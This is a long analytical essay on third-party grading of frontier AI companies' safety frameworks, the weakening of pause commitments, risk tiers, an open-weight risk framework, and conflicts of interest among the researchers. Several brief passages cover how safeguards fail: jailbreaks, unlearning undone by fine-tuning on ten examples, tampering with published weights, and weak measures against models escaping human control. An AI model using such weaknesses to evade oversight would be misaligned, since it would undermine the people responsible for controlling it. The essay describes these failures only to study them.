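| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2, equivalent to 44%, isn't directly comparable with its much lower July score because SaferAI had changed what it counted. In 2024 its researchers gave credit for anything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. They later counted only the safety framework, reasoning that it is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. The criteria also became more detailed.

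The change probably hurt Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of research. It had twice Meta's score in the first round, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and fell behind Meta in the second. A spokesperson told TIME that the ratings did not cover all of the company's safety work. Campos agreed that Google DeepMind did some good safety research, but said it made few solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

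The second and third rounds are easier to compare with each other, although xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks in between.

### From one sentence to a score

In the December study, a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means the company has started to think about the matter but gives few details, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". The criteria fall into the four parts of SaferAI's framework, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each part, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

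Under one criterion, a company must define its risk tolerance for every danger it covers, at least in words. Amazon does not state how much risk it will accept, but it describes abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", such as giving a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and use a biological weapon. The researchers treated this as an implied tolerance and gave Amazon 25%. They advised Amazon to state the maximum risk it will accept for each danger, ideally as a probability and a severity, and to keep this separate from its capability thresholds.

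Amazon scored 0% on both of the related criteria that require probabilities, so its average for defining a tolerance was 8%. It also scored 0% on its process for setting the tolerance, bringing its score for the whole topic to 7%. The topic makes up 35% of the marks for risk analysis and evaluation, where Amazon scored 16%. Its total score was 18%. The single criterion is worth about 2.3% of the total, so full marks on it would have raised Amazon's total by less than two points.

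Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, a reason for the score and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore check the quotation it is based on.

### Scores by dimension

The totals range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

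| Dimension | Best company | Median | Matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap between the median score and what is achievable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted existing practices, such as the risk officers and auditors that banks and power plants have had for decades. In risk analysis, by contrast, SaferAI's own attempts at modelling suggest that the methods may not exist yet.

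The 54% may be too optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make promises because their models are less capable. Some of these scores belong to G42, whose policy SaferAI helped write, but excluding G42 would lower the figure only to about 52%.

### Where companies lost marks

No company scored above 22% for setting a risk tolerance, and none states both an amount of harm and an acceptable probability for it. Meta scored highest because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI specifies an amount of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but not the probability it would accept.

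The thresholds meant to trigger safeguards are often just as vague. Several companies refer to "meaningful" or "material" help for an attacker without explaining how much that is. OpenAI is more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is crossed when a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. But no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

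Nine companies scored 0% for searching for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. Meta does better after release, because it says it may add new kinds of risk to its assessments. However, its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss an ability that causes only part of the damage.

Companies also leave themselves a lot of discretion. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". Four companies, including xAI, scored 50% for their commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, and none scored higher. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision.

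Few companies describe anyone independent who could challenge those executives. Only Anthropic scored above 25% on having an executive risk officer, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that person makes decisions or checks them. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its existing company audits cover its framework. It is unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

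Safeguards against a model escaping human control scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Most companies that discuss the problem describe research they intend to do. They are much more precise about security, where they can borrow from an established field. Amazon, for example, spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards.

Some practices scored well. Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic received the study's only 100%, for committing to a testing schedule based on both time and training computation.

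### Commitments that loosened

Stelling and colleagues compared old and new versions of several frameworks. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to immediately notify law enforcement to "we may notify". The August version dropped specific capability thresholds from the February draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

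Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. One of its earlier thresholds referred to AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version kept "substantially" but removed the example. The new framework also replaced three named internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models.

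OpenAI dropped its programme for finding "unknown unknowns" and its safety drills from its 2025 framework. Anthropic relaxed its level 3 security standard for threats from insiders about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which required that standard. Campos told TIME that this was "very bad process".

A company may have good reasons to loosen a rule. The original rule may have been badly designed, or the company may have shortened its public text without changing what its staff do. Stelling and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish the reasons for each change. The timing of Anthropic's revision is harder to excuse, because a rule does little to constrain a company that relaxes it just before it applies.

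### The developers' view of thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, represents six of the twelve companies. It defends a different way of setting limits in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Its members typically use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when it gains an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. The second determines whether the company can safely release the model or train it further with those safeguards in place.

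This resembles SaferAI's paired indicators, but the Frontier Model Forum does not require companies to derive both thresholds from a numerical limit on harm. It points to the lack of historical data and says that AI companies worry more than aircraft makers about deliberate misuse of their products. In an earlier brief, the forum accepted that companies could base decisions more directly on risk thresholds if they could estimate risk reliably. In the meantime, it considered Meta's approach, which starts from the outcomes to prevent, a promising compromise.

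The two sides disagree more about how to account for competitors. SaferAI marks companies down for judging their own risk against what others have released, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all do in some form. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed limit could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

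The forum also admits that relative limits can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by a tenth, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without anyone breaking a rule. The forum leaves the choice between fixed and relative limits open and suggests that companies might agree on a common approach.

The forum's doubts about numbers are reasonable, but they explain little of the low scores. The two criteria that require a probability in the risk tolerance make up less than 5% of the total. Removing them would raise Anthropic's score by less than two points. A lack of data also doesn't explain why so few companies commit to an internal audit.

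### How much the grades can show

The grades measure what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. xAI committed to sharing its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. As with Berkeley's ratings, a careful company that publishes little can score too low. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a precise capability threshold that is far too high.

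Some scores are debatable. Google DeepMind received 10% for a tolerance based on "heightened risk of severe harm", while Amazon received 25% for wording that is hardly more exact. Google DeepMind had explicitly declined to set a tolerance for misaligned models, which may explain the difference. At least one passage in the study also appears to be left over from an earlier draft. The summary of Google DeepMind includes praise for three councils that, according to another part of the study, the company no longer names.

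SaferAI also wrote the framework from which the study derives its criteria, and three of the study's six authors helped write it. A low score can therefore mean that a company manages risk badly or just differently. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 34% figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The comparison with what other AI companies have already promised is more informative, because it doesn't hold companies to the standards of a nuclear plant.

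Like SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of AI, placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July 2025. Unlike SaferAI, it ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, as did a separate scorecard called AI Lab Watch. Both assessments covered more than safety frameworks, so they are better for judging a company's safety work as a whole, while SaferAI's ranking is better for finding which company has made the firmest promises.

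### The frameworks of 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished grading. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that the risk depends on what all developers do and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Stelling and colleagues did not regrade the policy when they revised their study, but they noted that Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. They credited the company for explaining the change at length and cited this as an example for others.

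That was a mild response to the loss of a commitment that is essential in SaferAI's framework. The loss would also have little effect on Anthropic's score, because the criterion on halting development is worth only 3.25% of the total. Anthropic had scored 50% on it, so even a drop to zero would lower the total by only about 1.6 points. A weighted average helps find many small gaps, but it can hide the loss of a commitment that others depend on.

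The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was harsher, describing the companies' frameworks as fuller than before but with "weak teeth". The institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions, and urged Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0. None of the nine companies in the index earned more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic again came first and OpenAI second, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The grades also cover matters such as documented harms, so they are not directly comparable with SaferAI's scores.

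### Did the grades change any policy?

xAI is the company most likely to have acted because of its score. When it scored 0 in October 2024, Campos hoped it would publish something within six months, and it released a draft framework four months later. But xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish one, so it might have done so anyway. Meta, whose score rose from 14% to 22% after it published its first framework in February 2025, had made the same promise.

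OpenAI and Anthropic weakened parts of their frameworks between the first and second rounds of grading. xAI and Google DeepMind did so within about two months of the second, and lost marks on several criteria as a result. Other pressures on these companies outweighed any pressure from the grades.

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The research they cite is mostly about corporate responsibility and recruitment in other industries. One reference is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably a mistake in the bibliography. When they describe how the frameworks changed, they do not attribute any change to a grade.

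Companies may pay more attention to each other. Anthropic claims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If so, a company's safety staff may find SaferAI's list of the best existing practice on each criterion more useful than the company's total score. They can use the list to show their managers that a competitor has already made the promise they are asking for.

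## How did the community grow, and how independent is it?

GovAI, CLTC and SaferAI developed their first methods largely separately. From 2025 their researchers increasingly wrote together and with people from newer groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, led two of the joint papers: a memo on risk tiers and the *Open Problems* survey. Contributors to the survey also came from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy in Europe and the United States, and from AI Standards Lab, which drafts material for technical standards bodies. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that has written risk-management frameworks with AI developers in China, also contributed to the survey.

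The community is still small enough that the same people propose the methods, review the field and grade the companies. How much weight their findings deserve therefore depends partly on how independent they are.

### Risk tiers

In June 2025 the Oxford initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. *Risk Tiers* proposes that developers sort their models into categories of expected harm and decide in advance which safeguards each category requires. Four of its 15 authors worked at SaferAI, and a fifth, Schuett, worked at GovAI.

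In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. If a single level of expected harm separates the two tiers, it is between 0.85 and 0.95 minor harms and between 0.01 and 0.05 serious ones, so the serious harm counts as between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. Anyone who draws up tiers has to choose a ratio like this, even if they never write it down. Like SaferAI's framework, the memo leaves that choice to governments and the public.

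They prefer numerical tiers wherever analysts can produce reasonable estimates, and they consider cyberattacks the best candidate. Organisations already report many attacks, and AI should make easy attacks on weak systems more common before it makes hard attacks on strong systems possible, which would give analysts some warning. For risks that are harder to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, a developer would write representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that came true in full, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Developers would use capability thresholds only where scenarios did not work either, whereas most companies start with capabilities.

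Each tier also needs a buffer for measurement error, and the buffer should grow as the tiers become more dangerous. Suppose a tier ends at a 5% yearly chance of some harm, and a developer estimates its model's risk at 4%, give or take two points. The model belongs in the next tier up because its risk could be as high as 6%. The developer would repeat the assessment from before training until after release, since a newly discovered jailbreak can move an unchanged model into a higher tier.

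Caputo and colleagues left open how to match safeguards to tiers. Developers could be allowed to choose any combination that reduces the risk enough. In the paper's made-up example, a new way of training a model to refuse requests costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help. A developer could compare that with other safeguards and buy the cheapest reduction in risk. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. Letting developers choose is more efficient, but only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk, and SaferAI had already found that existing methods could not do this rigorously. For now, that favours the regulator's list, at least for basic measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

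The memo's treatment of benefits is similarly cautious. It grants that a very useful model might justify some extra risk, but says there is no good way yet to estimate how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or to compare that with deaths from a terrorist attack.

### Three kinds of open problem

The *Open Problems* survey followed in April 2026, with authors from 16 organisations. Ziosi and colleagues listed 39 unsolved problems and named who should work on each, such as regulators or developers' safety teams. They sorted the problems into three kinds, based on what was preventing a solution, but did not propose solutions.

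Some problems persist because researchers lack a scientific consensus. For example, they have not agreed on how a developer should judge the reliability of a safeguard that has no track record. Many AI safeguards are too new to have one, unlike fire sprinklers, whose past failure rates an engineer can look up.

Older industries combine individual risks into a judgement about the whole system, but AI developers usually accept or reject each risk separately. Combining the risks is difficult because they involve different kinds of harm. A cyberattack may cause financial losses, a biological attack may kill people, and a biased model may violate people's rights. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are small.

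In the remaining cases, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly. Risk managers accept that outside reviewers should be independent, but studies of early AI audits found that the developer often chose the reviewer, paid for the work and set its scope, and that some developers could block publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues list proposed remedies, including pooled funding, public declarations of conflicts of interest, auditors assigned in rotation by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

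Nearly half of the 39 problems involve a conflict with established practice. About a third are failures of implementation, and only about a fifth come from a lack of consensus, so more research alone would not solve most of them. The largest group includes two kinds of conflict, though. Sometimes AI practice has departed from the older method, as when companies set capability thresholds without any limit on harm, and the companies could change this. The older method can also fit AI poorly, as when a developer has no past disasters to learn from, and the company can't fix that by being more diligent. The community began by urging AI companies to copy other industries, but its survey suggests that copying will often not be enough.

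Ziosi and colleagues left out risk governance to keep the survey manageable. This is a significant gap because SaferAI found companies furthest behind their competitors' existing promises in that area.

### A framework for models that anyone can download

Most of these methods assume that a developer can see how people use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, published guidance for such developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

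Under the new framework, a developer should judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded attacker could turn it into, because one attacker can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Testers with full access to the weights should try to do the same before release, for instance by training the model further on harmful material. The developer should also set lower capability thresholds than it would for a model available only through its own servers. Tse and colleagues cite Berkeley's work on intolerable risks when they argue that downloadable models need a different margin of safety.

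They have little confidence in safeguards that a developer adds after training. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after researchers trained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, because an attacker cannot reactivate something the model never learned, but it does not help when the attacker supplies the missing information in a prompt.

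The test results place the model in one of three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if even a tampered version would carry an acceptable risk. It should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, perhaps to vetted researchers first, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, others have to respond, such as the websites that host copies.

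The zones depend on a "holistic judgment" of four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences but not in one without them. Published weights reach both countries, though, which suggests that the limit should be based on the less prepared one. The framework has no formula for combining the factors, so two developers could put a model in different zones based on the same results. It also calls for lighter checks on models well below the frontier. That is reasonable for a single release, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

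Z.AI helped write the framework, but the framework doesn't commit the company to following it. Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to developers in general. Their example of good practice is Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3, a model announced in August 2026. Z.AI says it had vetted security partners test the model first, then broadened access, and released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. This is evidence that Z.AI staged one release before the framework appeared, but weak evidence of how it will handle the next model.

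Z.AI, under its former name Zhipu AI, had promised in Seoul to publish its own safety framework, and publishing general guidance for the industry does not clearly fulfill that promise. Stelling and colleagues counted the company among six that had not published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies, and Z.AI is not among them.

### Who pays for the research?

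A developer that helps write the rules for its own releases has an obvious interest in what those rules require. Nonprofits have less obvious interests, and GovAI's finances are a useful example.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and about 60% of it went on staff. It ended the year with 40 full-time staff and planned to expand its research team by another 25–50% in 2026. Its institutional donors were Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Individuals also gave through online platforms.

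GovAI says that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy and that it does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations. It names no government among its funders, though in 2025 it advised governments and lent staff to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD.

This arrangement protects GovAI from the most direct conflict of interest, since no AI company can threaten to cut its budget. It also makes GovAI heavily dependent on one foundation, which has personal ties to an AI company. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, so when Williams and Freund analysed that revision for GovAI, they were assessing the work of a co-founder of their employer's main funder. A reader would want to know about this connection, although nothing suggests that it changed what they wrote, and they reported plainly that Anthropic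 had dropped its commitment to pause.

GovAI requires staff with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision concerned, and those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions on it either. Such rules work for a particular decision, such as whom to hire, but are less useful against a funder's influence on which topics a whole organisation studies, because that influence affects everyone at once.

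GovAI depends on a few donors, according to its accounts. This is weak evidence that a single funder controls the field, because the accounts do not show that SaferAI, CLTC or the Oxford initiative depend on the same donors.

### The policy that SaferAI helped write and then graded

SaferAI had a more specific conflict of interest. When G42 announced its safety framework in February 2025, it thanked METR and SaferAI for supporting the framework's development, and on its website it describes the framework as built "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI graded the framework five months after the announcement. In the December version of the study, G42 scored 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

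Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes. They also publish their reasons, so a sceptical reader can check whether they were generous.

Even if the graders were completely fair, a policy written with SaferAI's help was likely to match SaferAI's idea of a good policy, and the breakdown of G42's marks suggests that it did. The company scored within three points of the median for identifying, analysing and treating risks. Its governance score was 38%, nearly twice the median of 20% and higher than OpenAI's. With a median governance score, its total would have been about 20%, level with Google DeepMind and just behind Meta. G42 had promised internal governance audits and yearly external reviews, which are the kinds of measure that SaferAI's criteria reward.

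So G42's third place is poor evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind. The conflict has little effect on the study's main finding, because G42's 24% is still a low score and the other eleven grades do not depend on G42's.

### Where the researchers go next

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to carry out its new law on frontier AI. Scott Singer of Carnegie wrote it with Marta Ziosi and 11 others, including researchers from GovAI and Berkeley, and five people advised them. Six of these 18 people had changed employer by the time the report appeared.

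| Person | Where they did the work | Employer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
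| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Two of the six went to companies the law regulates, two to GovAI's main funder, and one to an agency of the state the report advises. Ziosi moved to another research institute. The report discloses all six moves and, for everyone but Ziosi, states that they had finished the work before moving. That is good practice, but it cannot rule out that someone was already hoping for the new job while writing.

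People who train at GovAI go on to work for the same employers. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and hosted 81 fellows, or 74 by another count in the same annual report. About 60% of past fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Fellows who finished in 2025 have gone to organisations including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers who spent a year at GovAI have moved to Microsoft, the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI also gives AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, so its researchers may advise former colleagues.

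### Does closeness narrow the field or inform it?

A critic could argue that these ties limit what researchers are willing to think. When a few organisations choose the trainees and a few foundations pay for their work, people with unusual views may never enter the field. Those who enter know that their next employer may be a company they are writing about, or a foundation that funds their colleagues. This can affect which questions they find interesting, even if they hide nothing.

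The joint papers give this argument some support. Papadatos of SaferAI and Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both the risk tiers memo and the *Open Problems* survey, and Casper also commented on the Chinese framework. The survey names four studies that apply established risk management to frontier AI, and at least two of them share an author with the survey. A policymaker who reads all these papers may think several groups reached the same conclusion independently, when some of the same people worked on several of the papers. The AI Now Institute, whose researchers accuse AI safety groups of weakening the standards of safety engineering, is not among the survey's 16 organisations.

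The opposite argument is that nobody can do this work well without close contact with companies and governments. Companies hold the test results and usage records that researchers need. Governments need people who can tell a strong safety framework from a weak one, and few people could do this before groups like GovAI began to train them. Caputo and colleagues point out that governments are better placed than companies to learn what malicious groups can do, so a good risk estimate requires the two to share information. They add that anyone who arranges this sharing must guard against undue influence.

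The community's published work seems to reflect more than one view. SaferAI would give developers less discretion than GovAI's researchers would, and Berkeley's thresholds cover discrimination and lost jobs, which many other frameworks ignore. GovAI's researchers have also criticised companies for policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model. The groups disagree less about the more basic assumption that developers can keep building more capable models as long as they measure and limit the risks. If funding and careers have narrowed the field, the effect would be easiest to miss on this assumption, because there is no record of papers that nobody proposed.

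Independence matters more for grades and audits than for arguments about how to set a threshold. Anyone can check an argument, whoever paid for it, but few readers will recheck 780 scores and almost none can inspect a company's models. The remedies that Ziosi and colleagues list for auditors would also suit researchers who grade companies. Carnegie's footnotes already meet the standard for declaring conflicts, and SaferAI could have gone further than a footnote by asking another group to grade G42.

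## Did the researchers shape the summit commitments?

Governments and AI companies have met at four summits: Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and India (February 2026). In Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which contain many terms that GovAI's and Berkeley's researchers also use, such as "thresholds" and "residual risk". But risk managers in many industries use the same terms, so the shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence that the researchers shaped the commitments.

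The best evidence of influence is that a researcher helped write the commitments. A citation is weaker evidence, because an official may cite a paper for a minor point or after making up their mind. Similar wording is the weakest, because the research and the commitments may both have drawn on an earlier source. It is stronger evidence if few people held the idea at the time, and no evidence if the research came out after the commitments.

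### The UK paper of October 2023

In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked leading AI companies for their safety policies. The companies published the policies on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper that described nine practices as a "potential menu" for developers and required none of them.

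The first practice was "responsible capability scaling". A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The thresholds were meant to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one. The paper also suggested risk acceptance criteria, such as accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and a "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management", which resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett had proposed ten months earlier.

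GovAI had some part in this paper. The UK government thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions that included commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The list includes GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alignment Research Center, but not SaferAI or CLTC. This is close to the best kind of evidence, but the government did not say who contributed what, so GovAI may have proposed the risk thresholds or only corrected a sentence about them. The companies also saw the paper before publication.

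The paper cites GovAI's Markus Anderljung and his co-authors once, in a footnote to its claim that some training data may make a model more dangerous. The citation shows that officials knew GovAI's work, but it is not evidence of where the thresholds came from.

### Three promises in Seoul

The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, names no drafters and cites no research, although the archive warns that its copies may omit footnotes. The remaining evidence on whether researchers influenced the commitments is the wording of the text and the dates of the research.

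The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. In November 2023, Berkeley's profile had recommended that developers set a similar limit. The UK paper is a closer match because it had already advised companies to consult governments about their thresholds and to let outsiders check for breaches, and both points reappear in the Seoul text. The UK government co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its officials could easily have reused their own ideas.

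The research that most resembles this promise came too late to have inspired it. GovAI published its paper on risk thresholds in June 2024, a month after the summit. Officials could have seen a draft, but that is speculation. Berkeley's first working paper on intolerable risks followed in November and addressed a task set by the commitments, so in that case the summit influenced the researchers.

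The companies also promised to explain how their safeguards would keep risks within the thresholds and to go ahead only if the residual risk would stay below them. Residual risk is a standard term in risk management, and the UK paper had used it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already linked safeguards to levels of danger. SaferAI's method for calculating how good a safeguard must be appeared nine months after Seoul. The AGORA text also lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. A company can therefore keep this promise without stating a probability of harm, the number SaferAI's researchers most wanted.

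The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. GovAI's 2023 survey had found broad support for pausing in such cases, and NIST's framework had advised organisations to stop when a risk was unacceptable. But Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's limit on further development are closer precedents, because both were commitments developers had made about their own models.

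The companies agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the commitments do not mention GovAI's more distinctive proposals, such as internal audit, a chief risk officer or a board committee. This omission is only modest evidence that GovAI was not closely involved, because the companies had to accept the text and might have rejected such proposals.

### Did the companies write the promises first?

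The commitments may instead have generalised what Anthropic, OpenAI and METR had already written. METR says it introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Three of the sixteen companies had published one by the time of the summit, and Amodei had described the if-then structure to governments at Bletchley. In a press release reposted on UKPOL, the UK government described responsible capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". The term also resembles the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

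This explanation fits well with the promise to halt and the link between thresholds and safeguards. It fits less well with the option of basing thresholds on risk estimates, since Anthropic and OpenAI had based theirs on capabilities. GovAI could have suggested that option, but so could any official who had worked on nuclear safety.

Most likely, METR and the companies supplied the basic structure, GovAI and others helped the UK government add detail in 2023, and officials carried much of the result into the Seoul commitments. On this account, nonprofit researchers mattered, because METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center. But the evidence for METR's role is much stronger than the evidence for GovAI's, and no comparable evidence exists for SaferAI or CLTC.

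### Who kept the promise?

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. Three days before it began, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to its list of signatories (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still counted twelve in December.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Two of the twelve companies that published frameworks, Magic and Nvidia, had signed after the original sixteen, so only ten of those sixteen had kept their promise to publish one.

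A company could publish a framework without meeting its other commitments. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had not fully met the commitments, according to a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy (2025). Not every company had put its promise to halt in its framework. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December comparison, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere's had neither. Stelling and colleagues add that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

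By June 2026, Mistral and Z.AI still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had by then weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both kinds of halt, and the institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. Even so, the loss of a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control.

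The guidance that Z.AI later wrote with Concordia AI does not fill the gap. However, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages, and a Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese signatures would help companies around the world converge on common practices. It pointed out that China's own industry commitments already used language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed soon afterwards, but both are on METR's list of companies without a framework.

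### The search for shared thresholds

Governments also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds and to work on proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

At the Paris summit's session on thresholds, some participants warned against comparing AI to older industries. The OECD's account ends with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. The account contains good evidence that GovAI influenced the discussion. It cites GovAI's paper for the aviation limit, and it defines thresholds in almost the same words as an OECD survey that credits the definition to that paper.

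GovAI researchers helped run *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which asked experts to rate 98 statements on the same −2 to 2 scale as GovAI's 2023 survey. Two of Schuett's co-authors are at Oxford and three are at the OECD. One of the Oxford co-authors, Robert Trager, also holds a post at GovAI.

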